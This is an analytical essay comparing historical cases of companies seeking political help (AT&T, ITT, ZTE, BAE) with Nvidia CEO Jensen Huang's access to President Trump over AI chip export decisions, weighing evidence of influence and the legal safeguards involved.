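The satellite makers wanted President Clinton to let them export. Other companies have gone to national leaders to escape a lawsuit, penalty or criminal investigation, with mixed results. AT&T settled an antitrust suit in 1956 on terms that did its main business little harm. In 2006 British investigators dropped a fraud inquiry into the arms company BAE, and in 2018 President Trump lifted a ban that had shut down the Chinese telecom company ZTE. But ITT in 1971 and AT&T in 1982 had to give up large parts of their businesses, even though they too had powerful friends in Washington.

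### AT&T, 1953 to 1956

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, for breaking antitrust laws. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, so rival manufacturers had few customers. The government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and have it split into three companies, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*.

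The Defense Department had a reason to take AT&T's side, because the company built missiles and managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Greene (1983), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, describes how AT&T used this connection in an earlier suit against it. Harold Greene was the federal judge in the later case, and he drew on a congressional investigation of the earlier one. In February 1952 the president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the earlier suit suspended until the end of the Korean War. Nobody in Lovett's department had checked whether a trial would interfere with military work, but a month later he wrote to the attorney general, who refused.

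AT&T did better after President Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953. That June the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, whose department was suing AT&T, spoke privately with the company's general counsel, T. B. Price, during a judicial conference at a West Virginia resort. According to a memo Price wrote the following March, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T look for practices it could agree to stop without hurting its business much. The memo is one side's account, written months later, but the settlement looked much like what Price described.

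That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain why the department should want the case to end. AT&T responded with a memo worded as if the department had written it. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a letter that matched the memo except for two minor changes, and had it hand-delivered to Brownell. The letter warned that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". If Brownell didn't know where the text came from, he would have mistaken AT&T's argument for the military's own judgment.

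The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies, could have given a more independent opinion. In 1955 the Justice Department asked the FCC whether AT&T had to give up Western Electric. The department also told AT&T about the request, and AT&T promptly contacted each commissioner. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC lawyer, drafted the reply. In one paragraph he admitted that the FCC didn't know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, and in another he pointed out that the FCC's powers depended on its resources. The FCC sent the reply without either paragraph and advised that the separation wasn't essential.

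A judge in New Jersey approved the settlement on January 24, 1956, after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long. The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement between the two sides that a court enforces as its own judgment. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of nearly all unregulated businesses and license its patents to anyone who applied. Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, reported that one group of these patents numbered about 8,600 and included the transistor.

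The decree was mild, but it had consequences. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the patent licensing led to more inventions by young and small companies, though not in telephone equipment, where AT&T still had its monopoly. In *The AT&T Case* (2009), Thomas Kauper called the decree "profoundly anticompetitive" because it kept AT&T out of new markets, above all computers. Kauper had reason to think the first case had failed, since he ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1972 to 1976 and brought the next case against AT&T.

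The settlement drew a "firestorm of public criticism", according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. A House subcommittee led by Representative Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat, investigated the settlement. The Justice Department refused to hand over its files. The Defense Department gave the subcommittee documents, but also gave them to AT&T the day after the company asked. The subcommittee reconstructed the events from the papers of AT&T, the Defense Department and the FCC, and in January 1959 it accused Brownell of a partiality toward AT&T that was "incompatible with the duties of his public office". Much of the case against him relied on Price's memo, which AT&T had kept. No comparable memo of Jensen Huang's telephone calls with Trump has become public.

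The investigation embarrassed the government but did not undo the settlement. Congress did not change how the Justice Department settles antitrust cases until 15 years later, when a second scandal persuaded it to act.

### ITT, 1969 to 1974

ITT began by operating telephone systems outside the United States. By the late 1960s it had bought so many unrelated businesses that it was one of the country's largest conglomerates. In 1969 Richard McLaren, President Richard Nixon's antitrust chief, sued over its mergers with the food service company Canteen, the sprinkler maker Grinnell and the insurer Hartford Fire. It was unclear whether antitrust law covered mergers between companies that neither competed nor traded with each other. McLaren told Congress he was willing to lose some cases to find out.

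Nixon had opposed this policy from the start. He wrote to Attorney General John Mitchell about it shortly before the Justice Department filed the ITT cases (Baker and Niefer, *Politics, Policy, and Antitrust*, 2026), but Mitchell supported McLaren anyway. Mitchell recused himself from the ITT cases because his old law firm had represented the company, and left them to his deputy, Richard Kleindienst.

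ITT's chief executive, Harold Geneen, still got a meeting with Mitchell in August 1970. Mitchell later testified that it lasted no more than 35 minutes and, at his insistence, covered only general policy. *Those Other ITT Documents*, a newspaper column preserved in the CIA's files, quotes a summary of ITT's confidential account, which describes a friendly meeting where Mitchell also talked about Nixon. ITT's whole defense was that the policy behind the lawsuit was wrong, so a rule against discussing the lawsuit meant little if Geneen could discuss that policy.

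ITT had won the Grinnell case in the lower court before Nixon intervened. On April 19, 1971, his adviser John Ehrlichman told him that the case would end unless the Justice Department filed its appeal papers by the next day. Nixon replied, "They're not going to file," according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *transcript of a conversation between the President, John Ehrlichman, and George Shultz* (1974). Nixon telephoned Kleindienst that afternoon.

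The call lasted about five minutes, and Nixon's taping system recorded it. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log*, Nixon told Kleindienst to stay out of the ITT matter and threatened to have McLaren out within an hour. Kleindienst said the brief was due the next day. "My order is to drop the God damn thing," Nixon said. "Is that clear?"

Kleindienst did not drop the appeal. The department asked the Supreme Court for more time, and two days later Mitchell went to see the president. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *WSPF transcript of a conversation between the President and John Mitchell*, prepared for the Watergate prosecutors, Mitchell defends McLaren and tells Nixon that his own economic advisers had started the campaign against conglomerates. Nixon backed down, and the department filed the appeal in May. Mitchell could talk him out of the order partly because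 he was Nixon's former law partner and campaign manager. Like Marco Rubio with the Blackwell chips, Mitchell used his personal access to the president to defend what his department was doing.

The court never decided the appeal because McLaren settled all three cases that summer. ITT kept Hartford, the company it wanted most. It agreed to sell Canteen, the Avis car rental company, part of Grinnell and several other businesses. It also agreed to make no more very large acquisitions without permission.

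In the same months, ITT's hotel subsidiary, Sheraton, pledged money to help bring the 1972 Republican convention to San Diego. The columnist Jack Anderson revealed the pledge on February 29, 1972, and quoted a memo attributed to the ITT lobbyist Dita Beard that linked the pledge to the settlement. Beard denied writing the memo. Anderson put the pledge at $400,000, while ITT said it was no more than $200,000 and was meant to promote a new hotel. The Republicans moved the convention to Miami Beach.

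Baker and Niefer argue that McLaren probably settled for his own reasons. He testified under oath that he had known nothing about the pledge, his staff supported the terms, and he had already shown that he would defy the White House. The settlement also required ITT to sell Canteen, even though the government had lost that case in the lower court. Baker was a senior member of McLaren's staff and is defending a former colleague, but prosecutors never charged anyone with trading the settlement for the money. Nixon's order is also poor evidence of a trade, because he had disliked the lawsuits since 1969 and gave the order before the pledge is known to have been made.

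The public learned about the pledge seven months after the settlement, but learned about Nixon's order much later. Kleindienst, who had protected the ITT case from Nixon, avoided questions about White House pressure at his Senate confirmation hearings in 1972 and became attorney general. He told the Watergate prosecutors about the call the following year. In 1974 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for failing to testify fully about Nixon's attempt to stop the case, and the judge suspended both the small fine and the month in jail.

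### What the Tunney Act requires

Congress passed the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act, commonly called the Tunney Act after its sponsor, Senator John Tunney of California, in December 1974. Its supporters cited the ITT settlement and the 1956 AT&T decree as examples of what it should prevent.

Under the act, the Justice Department must publish a proposed antitrust settlement and a statement explaining the case and the alternatives it considered. The public has 60 days to comment, and the department must respond. The company must also describe its contacts with government officials about the settlement. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest and may call witnesses or appoint experts.

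If these rules had been in place in 1956, the New Jersey judge could hardly have approved the AT&T decree after one short hearing, and AT&T would have had to disclose much of its lobbying at the Defense Department. But the act does not require disclosure of contacts between the company's lawyers in the case and the Justice Department, so Brownell's conversation with Price might have stayed secret. The act also covers only settlements that the government asks a court to approve, so it would not have applied to Nixon's order to let an appeal lapse or to a decision never to sue.

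Judges seldom reject a settlement under the Tunney Act. When one refused to approve a settlement with Microsoft in 1995, an appeals court reversed him and sent the case to another judge. In August 2026, a federal judge let Hewlett Packard Enterprise complete its $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment (Cooney, 2026, *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*). Baker and Niefer cite press reports that the attorney general's office had overruled antitrust officials who wanted to go to trial, that two of them lost their jobs, and that consultants close to the White House helped arrange the deal. The Tunney Act let state officials raise concerns about political influence, but the judge still approved the settlement (Law360, *DOJ's HPE Merger Settlement Approved Over State Objections*).

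### AT&T, 1981 and 1982

Kauper's division sued AT&T again in November 1974, this time seeking to break up the company. By then, the dispute was about long-distance calls as well as equipment. A new company, MCI, could carry calls between cities by microwave, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach customers' telephones, and AT&T refused to connect it on equal terms.

The trial began in January 1981, just before President Ronald Reagan took office. Justice Department lawyers had nearly agreed to a settlement in which AT&T would have given up a few local companies and 40 percent of Western Electric. William Baxter, a Stanford law professor and Reagan's choice for antitrust chief, found it unacceptable, and the trial went on.

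AT&T's officers had been asking Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and other officials for help. Weinberger and Baldrige publicly called for Reagan to drop the antitrust case against the company. A cabinet task force with no member from the Justice Department then recommended dismissal. According to Kauper, who got much of his account from Baxter, nearly the whole cabinet agreed, and Reagan probably did too.

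The Defense Department again argued that the country's security depended on keeping AT&T whole, and again relied on the company's help. Officials prepared a study of the dangers of a breakup after at least three meetings with AT&T employees, who also gave them a box of materials. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), Judge Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that AT&T had not written the study, but that the department had relied on the company for nearly all the technical content and that nobody at the department had seriously checked it. He let AT&T use the study as evidence because the department had held the same view since at least 1956, but gave it less weight than he would have given independent work. He did not blame AT&T for helping when asked, but he criticized the Defense employees involved.

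Baxter continued the case, and on January 8, 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. They were reorganized into seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric and its long-distance business, and it could now enter the computer industry because the settlement replaced the 1956 decree that had kept it out.

The case against AT&T survived partly by luck. Attorney General William French Smith had recused himself because he had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary, which left Baxter in charge. Kauper thinks Smith would probably have dropped the case. The recusal rule was meant to prevent favoritism toward AT&T, but it may have decided the outcome by removing the one official who could overrule Baxter without involving the president.

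Greene helped as well when, in September 1981, he refused to dismiss the case after hearing the government's evidence and wrote that it showed AT&T had broken the antitrust laws. Reagan could still have ordered Baxter to drop the case, but he would have had to explain why he was rescuing a company that seemed to be losing in court. The ruling also gave AT&T a reason to settle. Kauper suspects that Greene used such strong language partly to help the Justice Department in its argument with the rest of the administration.

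Reagan's advisers also remembered ITT. James Baker, the White House chief of staff, worried about how it would look if the president stopped the case, and someone at a White House meeting brought up Dita Beard. The scandal was ten years old, but the people around the president had learned from it that helping a large company out of an antitrust suit could damage a president politically. Fear of scandal is a weaker protection than a law because it depends on people remembering the last scandal.

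The Justice Department and AT&T then tried to avoid a full Tunney Act review. They filed the agreement in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree and told Greene that they were dismissing the case in his court. He called their reasoning "disingenuous", and they agreed to follow the act's procedures. More than 600 people and organizations sent comments. AT&T also filed a description of its contacts with officials about the settlement.

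Greene approved the breakup only after the two sides accepted ten changes. The local companies got the profitable Yellow Pages directories, for example, and AT&T had to stay out of electronic publishing over its own network for at least seven years. Greene said he examined the agreement more closely than usual because of how the same parties had settled the first case in 1956.

### ZTE, 2018

ZTE makes telephone network equipment and smartphones in Shenzhen, China. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American technology to Iran and lying to investigators, and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The punishment included a seven-year ban on buying American goods, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE kept its promises. ZTE had told the government that it was disciplining 35 employees involved in the scheme. BIS found that ZTE had paid nearly all of them their full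 bonuses, and imposed the ban in April 2018.

ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. Its most effective advocate was Xi Jinping, who asked Trump to look into the matter. On May 13 Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", that too many Chinese jobs had been lost, and that he had told the Commerce Department "to get it done". John Bolton, the national security adviser at the time, had fallen out with Trump by 2020, when he wrote in his memoir that Xi had told Trump he would owe him a favor in return. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser who had not fallen out with Trump, also described the decision as a personal favor to Xi.

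The Commerce Department announced new terms in June. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted for ten years compliance monitors chosen by BIS. The terms were severe, and American suppliers got a customer back. But ZTE had broken its first agreement, and it escaped the punishment that BIS had reserved for such a breach.

The president had announced his role himself, so Congress knew about it in time to act. On June 18 the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defense bill that would have restored the ban. Two of the main supporters of the ZTE provision, Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen, are now among Howard Lutnick's critics. The House bill lacked the provision, the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators for the two chambers dropped it in July. The final law instead restricted the use of ZTE and Huawei equipment by federal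 agencies and their contractors.

BIS lifted the ban on July 13. A week earlier, the United States had imposed its first large round of tariffs on Chinese goods, so any goodwill from the favor did not prevent a trade war. ECRA, which now governs AI chip exports, was part of the same defense law that had nearly restored the ban. Congress left the president as free to override BIS as he had been with ZTE.

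### BAE and Saudi Arabia, 2004 to 2008

BAE Systems is Britain's largest arms company. Since the 1980s it had supplied Saudi Arabia with combat aircraft under a series of agreements called Al-Yamamah, worth more than £40 billion. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, began investigating whether BAE had paid Saudi officials to win the business. BAE denied wrongdoing.

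The company had long been close to the prime minister's office. Robin Cook, foreign secretary from 1997 to 2001, wrote in his memoirs that BAE's chairman seemed to have "the key to the garden door to No 10". He added that he had never known Downing Street to make a decision that would inconvenience BAE. Cook had lost arguments over arms exports and later resigned from the government over Iraq, so he wasn't neutral. He was also describing the years before the investigation, and he died before it ended.

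In November 2005, BAE's lawyers wrote to the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, asking for the investigation to stop. They said that continuing it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and threaten a large new order for Typhoon fighters. Goldsmith consulted other ministers, and several shared the concern, but he and Robert Wardle, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, decided to continue.

In autumn 2006, the investigators were close to obtaining Swiss bank records. Saudi representatives now threatened to end cooperation against terrorism as well as cancel the Typhoon purchase. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to Goldsmith in December, urging him to consider the consequences. Britain's ambassador to Saudi Arabia told Wardle that lives in Britain were at risk. Wardle stopped the inquiry on December 14, and Goldsmith announced the decision in Parliament the same day. Saudi Arabia ordered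 72 Typhoons the following year.

BAE's own request had failed, and the investigation stopped only after Saudi Arabia made threats. The company benefited, but its access to Downing Street may have mattered little by then. The commercial and security arguments are hard to separate, though, because the Saudi government made both threats for the same purpose. Wardle said he had acted because of the danger to life, not to protect the sale. Britain had signed an international convention on bribery that forbids countries to let economic interests or relations with another state influence such an investigation.

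Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, took Wardle to court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat without doing enough to resist it. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling. The judges held that Wardle had honestly weighed the danger and that the law left the choice to him. One of them, Baroness Hale, found it distasteful that an independent official had to give way to threats, but agreed that his decision was lawful.

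The lawsuit failed to restart the investigation, but it made the correspondence between ministers public. American prosecutors continued their own case, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the US government and paid a $400 million fine.

Britain changed some of its rules. Under a 2009 protocol, the attorney general promised not to intervene in individual prosecutions except where national security required it, an exception that would still have allowed intervention in the BAE case. The Bribery Act of 2010 made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery and let the head of the Serious Fraud Office, instead of the attorney general, approve prosecutions.

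### What separated the cases

In the two cases that survived pressure from above, officials resisted it and could not easily be ignored. Nixon could have fired Kleindienst and McLaren, but his friend Mitchell advised against a fight. Reagan could have overruled Baxter, but only publicly and in the middle of a trial. Brownell himself wanted to end the earlier AT&T case, and BIS was not independent of the president, who told it to help ZTE. Wardle was legally independent but relied on ministers and diplomats for his information about the danger.

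Security arguments came up in most of these disputes, but someone outside the government tested them in only two. Greene questioned how the Defense Department had prepared its study of the telephone network. The British courts reviewed the Saudi threat, but only after the investigation had stopped, and they did not question how serious the threat was. ECRA rules out most court review, so a judge is unlikely to examine the security case for selling an AI chip.

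| Case | Who could have refused | What a court did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1953–1956 | Brownell, who wanted to settle | Approved the decree after a short hearing | Gave way: AT&T kept Western Electric |
| ITT, 1971 | Kleindienst and Mitchell, who resisted | Had an appeal pending when Nixon intervened | Mostly held: ITT kept Hartford but sold other companies |
| AT&T, 1981–1982 | Baxter, who refused to drop the case | Heard the evidence, ruled against dismissal and reviewed the settlement | Held: AT&T gave up its local companies |
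| ZTE, 2018 | BIS, which had to follow the president's instruction | Nothing, once Trump intervened | Gave way: ZTE escaped the ban |
| BAE, 2004–2008 | Wardle, who resisted in 2005 but not in 2006 | Reviewed the decision afterwards and upheld it | Gave way: the inquiry ended |

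## How can one tell whether access changed a decision?

Historians know what Nixon ordered in the ITT case because a tape recorded it. The public record of Jensen Huang's conversations with Trump consists largely of dates, which show that Huang met the president and that Nvidia got something it wanted days or weeks later.

That sequence proves little by itself, because executives ask for meetings when a decision is near, and presidents invite people whose companies they already want to help. Google's case raised the same difficulty. A 2015 Wall Street Journal article claimed that frequent White House visits by Google executives were instrumental in ending a federal antitrust investigation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Three of the commissioners who had closed the investigation replied that they had followed the advice of their own lawyers and economists.

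To say that Huang influenced a decision is to say that without him it would have been different, later or more expensive for Nvidia.

### Other explanations for the decisions

Trade talks with China are the best alternative explanation for the H20 reversal in July 2025. Howard Lutnick linked it to rare earth magnets at the time, and both governments eased other restrictions. The talks explain the H200 approval in December less well, because Trump and Xi had already agreed to their truce by then. Beijing also soon told companies to stop ordering the chip, so the approval had little value as a concession, though Trump may not have known that when he made it.

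Trump also had his own views. In 2018 he rescued ZTE at Xi's request, so he was willing to trade away export enforcement long before Huang had access to him. Huang has said that Trump "would like American companies to win around the world", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. But Trump's administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, and his general outlook can't explain why it changed course by July.

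Some of Trump's advisers wanted the sales anyway. David Sacks argued for them inside the White House, and Lutnick helped Huang make his case. Their support is hard to treat as a separate explanation, because Caputo and Curi wrote that Huang had largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips kept China dependent on the United States. If Huang persuaded the advisers and they persuaded the president, access still mattered, but indirectly.

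Finally, others besides Huang were asking. AMD also wanted to sell in China, and Nvidia's lobbyists and general counsel pressed the company's case far more often than Huang spoke to Trump. If Huang had not spoken to him, the president would probably have heard much the same argument from someone less prominent.

These explanations can be true at the same time. A president who wants a trade deal needs to know which chip he can give up with little loss, and a chief executive who sells the chips is an obvious person to ask.

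### Whether donations buy meetings

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so it is hard to tell from ordinary records what their donations gained them. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. The request to about a third of the offices, chosen at random, described the members as donors, while the request to the rest described them as local constituents.

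The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended a meeting at 12.5 percent of the offices that knew about the donations and 2.4 percent of the others. When the researchers also counted other senior staff, the offices that knew provided such a meeting three to four times as often. Because the offices were assigned at random, this is good evidence that knowing about the donations caused the difference, although the 12.5 and 2.4 percent figures represent only eight and three meetings. The researchers recorded who came to the meeting but did not test whether anybody changed a vote.

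In a later experiment, reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. This result is compatible with the earlier one because a clerk has a legal duty to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

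*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying records, argues that legislators give their limited time to people who bring electoral support or useful information. Few officials knew as much about the chip market as Huang, who also ran one of the most valuable companies in the world. He would probably have got his meetings without the $1 million dinner or the $25 million for the ballroom. The experiments therefore apply more to small donors, who are noticed mainly for their gifts, than to him.

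### Measuring the value of access with share prices

Researchers who want to know what a connection is worth often use an event study, which compares a company's share price with what it would probably have done on an ordinary day:

- abnormal return = actual return − predicted return
- predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is its sensitivity to the market, both estimated from earlier months. If β is 2 and the market rises 1 percent, the share should rise about 2 percent, and only a rise beyond that counts as abnormal. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

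*All the president's friends*, by Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang (2020), applied this to White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015. The logs recorded 2,286 visits by top executives, according to Conversable Economist's *Corporate Benefits from White House Visits* (2017). The study followed share prices from 10 days before a visit to as many as 120 days after it, and on average the shares did better than predicted. An earlier brief by Brown and Huang put the profit from extra government contracts at 0.09 percent of a company's value, about 11 percent of the average gain over 51 days. That implies a total gain of roughly 0.8 percent. Regulators also seemed to treat the companies more gently, judging by the tone of news reports.

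Executives may visit when their companies are about to do well, so Brown and Huang looked at the 2016 election, whose surprise result made connections to the Obama administration less useful. FA Magazine's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price* reports that companies with that access underperformed by about 0.8 percentage points in three days. The election is better evidence than the visits because no executive chose its date. Some of the companies may have lost value because Trump opposed policies they liked, but the researchers compared them with otherwise similar firms.

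Nobody can easily repeat the study for Nvidia. Trump closed the visitor logs to the public in April 2017, citing national security and privacy. Even public logs would not include the dinner at Mar-a-Lago and the phone calls that made up most of Huang's contact with Trump. Huang said in June 2026 that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, 2026).

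### When connections are worth a lot

The most famous estimate of the value of political connections comes from Indonesia under President Suharto. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman 2001) used a consultancy's ratings of how much each company depended on Suharto to compare how share prices reacted to rumors about his health between 1995 and 1997. When a rumor spread, the shares of closely connected companies fell further than those of other companies, and the gap was wider when the rumor was more alarming. Investment bankers in Jakarta guessed that Suharto's death would cut the whole market by 20 percent. Fisman applied the pattern to a fall of that size and estimated that the best-connected companies owed about 23 percent of their value to him, according to a survey quoted in gaddeswarup's *Survey paper on corruption* (2012).

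The 23 percent figure depends on the bankers' guess, but the investors were right to worry. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank paper, found that companies connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned.

Fisman and several colleagues later applied the method to companies with personal ties to Dick Cheney, the American vice president from 2001 to 2009, using events such as his heart attacks. They estimated the value of those ties at zero. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, found that ties to Timothy Geithner did have value when Barack Obama chose him as Treasury secretary in November 2008. Shares in financial companies with ties to Geithner rose about 6 percent more than predicted on the first full day of trading after the news, and about 12 percent more over ten days. They fell when tax problems threatened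 his confirmation.

One explanation for the difference is that the Treasury was then deciding which banks to rescue, with little time and few fixed rules. AI chip licensing in 2025 and 2026 looks more like the Treasury case than the Cheney case, since the president and the commerce secretary had wide discretion and courts could review very little of what they did. The comparison suggests that Huang's access could have been valuable, but it doesn't show whether he used it successfully.

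Share prices can also fail to reveal a connection. In the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, oil executives bribed a cabinet member for leases on federal oil reserves. Fohlin and Teodorescu (2019), in *The Value of Cronyism*, found that insiders had traded on most of the news before the public learned of one company's leases. An event study limited to the announcement day would have understated the bribes' value.

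### Nvidia's shares on July 15, 2025

Nvidia announced on the evening of July 14, 2025 that it would get licenses for the H20, so investors could first react in regular trading the next day. Its shares rose about 4 percent while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.4 percent. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.8, a plausible figure for Nvidia at the time.

- Predicted return: 1.8 × −0.4 = −0.7 percent
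- Abnormal return: 4.0 − (−0.7) = 4.7 percent

Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion, so the abnormal gain was nearly $190 billion. That seems far too much for the H20 alone. Nvidia had expected the restriction to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter, and $190 billion is almost six years of sales at that rate, before any costs. Investors were probably also betting that better chips would follow, or that trade relations with China were improving, as Lutnick's remarks about magnets that day suggested. New inflation figures and bank earnings also came out that morning. Nvidia ended up selling very few H20s, so the price rise reflected hopes that weren't met.

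The larger problem is that the calculation estimates the decision's value but doesn't show who caused it. AMD's shares rose about 6 percent on the same day, more than Nvidia's, even though no one was crediting AMD's chief executive with changing the president's mind.

Using the date of Jensen Huang's meeting instead wouldn't help much. Nvidia's shares were moving for many reasons that week, when it became the first company to close with a market value above $4 trillion. If unexplained moves of 2 percent a day are normal for Nvidia, they add up to about 14 percent over 51 days (2 × √51). An effect of 0.8 percent, the average in Brown and Huang's study, would be too small to detect amid that noise. Averaging 2,286 independent visits would reduce noise of the same size to about 0.3 percent, so the method can help estimate the average effect across executives but is almost useless for judging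 a single executive's visit.

### The five decisions compared

For a single company, the details of each decision are better evidence of influence than the company's share price. The table includes an assessment of Huang's influence in each case.

| Decision | Outcome | Timing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | None: the government imposed it | A few days' delay at most, on anonymous evidence | – |
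| H20 reversal, July and August 2025 | Possible, but trade talks explain it at least as well | Probably sped up the first licenses | Lowered the share Trump asked for, but Nvidia never paid |
| Blackwell refusal, October 2025 | None: Huang lost | None shown | – |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | Plausible but unproven | None shown | Probably lowered it |
| Stalled curbs, May to November 2026 | None shown | None shown for Huang; Lutnick reportedly caused delay | – |

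The April dinner is the easiest case, because the restriction followed within days.

On the H20 reversal, Trump said at a news conference in August 2025 that Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions, according to Ruwitch's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). This confirms the request, which Huang had played down in his account. It doesn't show that the request was decisive, and Trump likes to describe policy as a deal between himself and one other person.

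The evidence that access changed the timing is stronger. Nvidia had waited more than three weeks for the promised licenses when Huang went to the White House, and the Commerce Department reportedly began issuing them within two days. The trade talks can't easily explain that timing, because the government had already promised the licenses. But Trump told reporters that he had wanted 20 percent of the revenue in return for approval and that Huang had got him down to 15. The government may therefore have been holding back the licenses until Nvidia agreed to share revenue, in which case Huang's visit ended a delay that Trump's own demand had helped to cause.

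Huang's access and Nvidia's ballroom donation were the same for the Blackwell and H200 decisions, so neither can explain why Blackwell was refused and the H200 approved. The chips differed in strength, senior officials fought harder against Blackwell, and by December the truce with Xi was in place. Access may still have been necessary for the H200's approval, but it clearly wasn't enough to get Blackwell approved.

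Huang still wants to sell Blackwell to China, and told House investigators that doing so would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On the day he testified, Trump played down the curbs on the chip, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (2026). If Trump now approves the sale over the same objections from the same departments, that would be better evidence of Huang's influence than anything in the 2025 record.

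The choice of the H200 fits Huang's argument against deliberately weakened chips, but officials were already considering it before he met Trump in December. His months of public argument may have helped persuade them to consider it, but anyone with a good argument and a large audience can have that kind of influence.

The evidence for influence is strongest on the price of the H200. Huang described the bargaining under oath, and Trump described a similar negotiation over the H20. In both accounts, one from each side of the bargaining, the president settled for less than his opening figure, though he may have started high on purpose. Cameron reported that Huang told the investigators, "Of course, we would like it to be lower."

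His influence on quantity seems to have been weaker. On December 19, 2025, 11 days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on the license records. By May, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Half of those were AMD's, so Nvidia got approval for about a sixth of its request. Trump had decided to allow the sales and set the charge, but the conditions and the reviewers still limited how much each buyer could get.

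In the dispute over Megaspeed, it was Lutnick's access that seems to have mattered. Axios's sources described a pattern, which is harder to attribute to coincidence than a single approval that Commerce failed to carry out. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported similar complaints about other cases. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators turned to the FBI. Lutnick denies the report. If it is accurate, it suggests that he resisted these investigations in general, perhaps to protect Nvidia or the trade truce, or because he thought the controls were a mistake. No one has shown that Huang asked him to resist them.

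### What AMD's results add

If Huang's friendship with Trump won special treatment for Nvidia, AMD should have been treated less favorably. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had some access to Trump and traveled with him to Riyadh in May 2025, but nobody has described anything like Huang's late-night calls.

AMD did about as well as Nvidia. The government restricted its MI308 when it restricted Nvidia's H20, relented on both in the same week of July, and asked for the same 15 percent. The January 2026 rule covered AMD's comparable chips on the same terms as the H200. The licenses that BIS had approved by May 2026 covered about 580,000 Nvidia chips and about 300,000 from AMD, which J News Network identified as the MI325X. AMD was therefore licensed to sell about one chip for every two of Nvidia's, although its AI chip sales in 2024 were less than a twentieth of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

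Nvidia and AMD did differ over the 15 percent payment. Nvidia's general counsel told officials that the company would not pay without a legal basis, while Su said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay. Nvidia may have felt safer refusing because of Huang's standing with the president, or its general counsel may have been less willing to compromise than AMD's lawyers.

These results count against the idea that Trump favored Nvidia at its competitors' expense. They can't show that Huang's access was useless, because BIS bases its rules on what a chip can do, not on who makes it. When Huang argued for the H200, he was in effect arguing for AMD as well, and AMD got the result without bargaining for it. Testing whether his access mattered would require an American company with similar chips and a separate set of rules, and no such company exists.

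## Which safeguards held and which gave way?

Jensen Huang's access to President Trump would matter less if other people could block the decisions Huang wanted. In 2025 and 2026, most of the safeguards that can stop a decision gave way or did not apply to the president. Congress and the press later exposed much of what happened, usually too late to affect the sales.

In the table, "U.S.C." is the United States Code, which collects federal statutes, and "C.F.R." is the Code of Federal Regulations.

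| Safeguard | Legal basis | Can it stop a decision? | Result in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency review | Executive Order 12981; 15 C.F.R. Part 750 | Yes, unless the president overrules it | Gave way on the H200, though it may have cut quantities |
| Cabinet opposition | None | Only by persuading the president | Held on Blackwell, slow on Megaspeed |
| Ban on license fees | 50 U.S.C. § 4815 | Yes | Held for the H20; a tariff got around it for the H200 |
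| Ban on export taxes | Constitution, Article I, section 9, clause 5 | Yes | The same |
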